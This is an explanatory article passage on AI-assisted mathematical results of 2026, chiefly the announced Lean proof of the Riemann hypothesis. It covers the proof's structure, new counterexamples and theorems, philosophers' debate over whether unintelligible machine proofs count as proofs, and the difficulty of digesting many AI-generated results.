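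According to *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), a guide from a group that is reading the code, the proof has one hard estimate, an upper bound on a weighted count of primes. An upper bound is enough to exclude zeros with a real part above ½, because such a zero would add a large wave to the count, and the wave would rise as well as fall. A known symmetry excludes zeros with a real part below ½, since a zero with real part 0.3 would have a partner with real part 0.7.

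Liu reaches the hard estimate by limiting the size of one enormous determinant, a number calculated from a square table of other numbers, from above and from below. In simplified form, and without one further error term, the logarithm of the determinant for each row of the table is

at most *A* − *mR* + *L*

at least *A* − 3*L*

Here *R* measures how far the primes exceed their expected count, and *L* is an error. The number *m* is the length of a chain of *theta lifts*, a standard operation that turns one highly symmetric function into another. Both limits can hold only if

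*mR* ≤ 4*L*, or *R* ≤ 4*L* ÷ *m*

If *L* were 5, a chain of 10 lifts would show only that *R* is at most 2, while a chain of 1,000 would show that it is at most 0.02. The real chain has about √*x* lifts, and the ½ in the Riemann hypothesis comes from this square root. If the chain had only about the cube root of *x* lifts and everything else stayed the same, the argument would exclude only zeros with a real part above ⅔. A reader who can see this knows how the result would change if the length of the chain, an important part of the proof, were different.

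Most of the work goes into proving the two limits. In Liu's paper, proving the estimate takes about 600 pages, plus some 60 pages of appendices, while deriving the theorem from it takes about seven. The short accounts are short because they omit the proof of the limits, which is where Rubinstein's thirteen hypotheses and the bound missing from Holtz's paper belong.

### New ideas, or a long route through old ones

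Two other results of 2026 were easier to understand. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns rules that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. One such rule turns (*x*, *y*) into (*x* + *y*², *y*), and you can undo it by subtracting *y*² from the first number. A rule's Jacobian determinant measures how much the rule stretches space near each point. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same everywhere and not zero, another rule of the same kind will undo the first.

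By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that this is false for three or more numbers. To check a counterexample, a mathematician calculates the determinant and confirms that the rule sends two different starting points to the same place, which means it cannot be reversed. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, published that month, Tao noted that this one was extremely quick to verify but that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it. People could quickly see that the conjecture was false, but they still had to work out why such a rule exists and how anyone might have thought of it.

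In October, OpenAI announced 377 results on the same day, including a proof of the *quasi-Riemann hypothesis*. Under this hypothesis, the real parts of the zeros never exceed some fixed number smaller than 1, such as 0.99. The full Riemann hypothesis lowers that limit to ½. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported within two weeks that experts had unpacked the proof. It needed no new concepts, although mathematicians had long expected that it would. Alexander Dunn, one of the number theorists who studied it, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

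The proof relied partly on techniques that Dunn and his colleague Maksym Radziwiłł had pioneered, so the people best placed to explain it already knew some of the hardest parts. No group was similarly prepared for the full Riemann proof. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador used Claude to sort the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof had steps in 12 fields, more than any of the others, and 29 percent of the links between its steps joined different fields. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites, also thought it drew on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Each of these fields has specialists, but few people know all of them.

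Zador reports that mathematicians have so far found no new kind of mathematics in the proof, but his map could not have revealed one, because it had to assign every step to one of 35 existing fields using the names of files and results. Someone who sorted Évariste Galois's papers this way in 1832 would have put them all under "equations" and missed the idea of a group, which other mathematicians took decades to recognise as a subject of its own. Zador, a neuroscientist, also warns that he is not a mathematician.

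Alpöge describes the argument as a mix of old and new ideas, descended from a method that Sergei Stepanov introduced in 1969 for counting the solutions of equations in finite number systems. A polynomial of degree 12 can have at most 12 zeros, and a point where it vanishes three times over counts as three of them. If you build one that vanishes three times over at every solution of your equation, the equation has at most four solutions. The more times a polynomial of that degree vanishes at each solution, the lower this limit is.

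It is hard to find a counterpart in the ordinary whole numbers to vanishing several times over. In the new proof, each theta lift in the chain serves as this counterpart, so a longer chain gives a better limit. Alpöge says he steered the work towards a suitable setting, where he hoped to combine two quite different ideas, one of them new. He credits Claude with suggesting that the chain should have √*x* lifts.

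The parts of the proof seem to be mostly old, but their combination is new and very long. According to Zador, Tao said in March that a problem like this would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between previously unconnected areas. So far, the proof looks like the second. People may still come to see the long chain of lifts as a concept in its own right if it proves useful elsewhere, and there are early signs that it will. On 29 November, Liu and the company Axiom Math separately posted proofs that extend the result to a large class of other number systems. Both proofs use the same basic strategy but carry it out in substantially different ways.

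*The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) suggests that the proof may be mathematics' "Move 37" moment. DeepMind's program AlphaGo played that move against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Some commentators at first took it for a mistake, but players later worked out its purpose. The comparison gives some hope that people can understand the Riemann proof too, although a single move is much easier to discuss than a 700-page argument.

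### Whether a proof must be intelligible

Some philosophers deny that an answer of this kind settles a mathematical problem. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026), written in September about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, distinguishes two notions of proof. A *logical* proof is a valid deduction that a machine can check. An *intelligible* proof gives people ideas they can grasp, pass on and use to make further progress. The two used to go together, because nobody could have produced an enormously complicated logical proof without first understanding why the theorem was true. AI can now produce a logical proof without an intelligible one.

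De Toffoli and Duede accept that a Lean proof is an important contribution because it makes the result certain, but they hold that a real solution must be correct and intelligible. They quote the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, on why it asks for a proof: "Because a proof gives not only certitude, but also understanding." They also think that intelligible ideas without a correct proof are at least as serious a problem as a correct proof that isn't intelligible. Masullo's draft may be an example of the former if nobody can repair it.

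De Toffoli and Duede add an argument about trust in a later article, *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that a proof is special because in principle you can check it yourself, without taking anybody's word for it. Proofs have traditionally given people certainty in this way, and they can do so only if people can understand them.

This standard is stricter than the one mathematicians have applied in practice. The human proof of the classification of finite simple groups fills more than 10,000 journal pages by about a hundred authors, and probably nobody has checked all of it alone. De Toffoli and Duede could reply that somebody understood each page, which nobody could have said of Alpöge's files on 20 November. But that reply concedes that a community can understand a proof that no one person can. If so, a few dozen specialists with Liu's paper might be enough.

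People can also use a theorem without understanding its proof. In 1976 Gary Miller published a fast test for whether a number is prime, but he could prove that it never fails only by assuming the generalised Riemann hypothesis. A later version of the test checks a 100-digit number by running a short calculation with each whole number up to about 106,000. If none of these calculations shows that the 100-digit number is composite, it is prime. Alpöge's proof removes the assumption, so the test is now certain to be right, and people can rely on it without knowing what a theta lift is. (Mathematicians found a test that needs no such assumption in 2002, but it is slower.) Many other theorems that depended on the Riemann hypothesis are now proved unconditionally.

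The dispute is therefore partly about the word "proof". Someone who calls the Lean files a proof and someone who calls them only an answer can agree that the theorem is true and that, as Kevin Buzzard said in a remark McBurnett quotes, "we don't even know why the theorem is true". They may still disagree about how long the reason will remain unknown. Alpöge expected others to simplify the argument massively, perhaps at once. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, according to Torres, thought distilling its ideas would take years. So far both have been partly right. The code became more than 200 times shorter in five days, but the hard estimate still takes hundreds of pages, and simplification can stop well before a proof becomes easy to read, as it did with the four-colour theorem.

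### More proofs than readers

Before any of these autumn results appeared, Tao (2026) raised a different worry in a series of posts on 3 September. He wrote that a mostly AI-generated answer to the Navier–Stokes problem could come in a form that "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances". Engineers and weather forecasters can already simulate fluids well enough without a solution. Mathematicians valued the problem mainly for the methods they expected to develop while solving it, and they might lose the incentive to develop those methods once they knew the answer.

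OpenAI announced its answer five days later, and people did not give up on the subject. OpenAI's proof concerned a fluid pushed by an outside force. Ten weeks afterwards, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, with heavy use of AI, had a proof for a fluid without an outside force. Tao described the general strategy of this second proof as broadly clear. It starts from a computer-calculated approximate solution and shows that an exact solution lies close by, which is one of the approaches experts had expected to work. Work on this problem continued to produce methods that people could follow, but the problem is one of the most famous in mathematics. A less famous one might attract nobody once an AI had answered it.

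There may also be too many proofs for people to digest. According to Torres, most of the 377 results that OpenAI released on 6 October came from a single prompt each. If five specialists needed two weeks to digest each result, the whole set would take about 75 years of full-time work for one person. Many of the results presumably deserve far less attention than the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, but someone has to look at them to find out which.

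AI can shorten this work, as it did for Rubinstein, Sernau and Liu, but a person who wants to follow a proof still has to spend hours doing the last part themselves. Mathematicians have also had little reason to spend that time, since their profession rewards proving a theorem first far more than explaining it well. In his lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in summer 2026, which McBurnett quotes, Tao asked his colleagues to put less emphasis on generating proofs and more on digesting them. He thought the most valuable stage was when a theorem is "given its right proof rather than its first proof".

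In October, Tao (2026) suggested a way to practise in *An experimental AI-math challenge*, which invited people to use AI to help them understand arguments about *Siegel zeros*. These are hypothetical zeros very close to 1 that would cause problems throughout number theory. OpenAI and others had been working on them, and Tao had just published a sketch of a proof that they do not exist. The challenge was to try such arguments on the *tenth discriminant* problem. Carl Friedrich Gauss had found nine number systems of a certain kind in which every number factors into primes in only one way, and mathematicians proved in the 1960s that there is no tenth. Because mathematicians already know the answer, they can see exactly how much each new argument achieves and where it falls short.

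About half of all new mathematics papers now disclose some contribution from AI, according to a column in Quanta Magazine, and the true share is probably higher. Some journals and archives may start to ask authors how much of their own papers they understand. Hexagon, a new archive for mathematical papers, requires a person to take responsibility for each submission and to disclose how much of the text an AI wrote and how much of it they understand.
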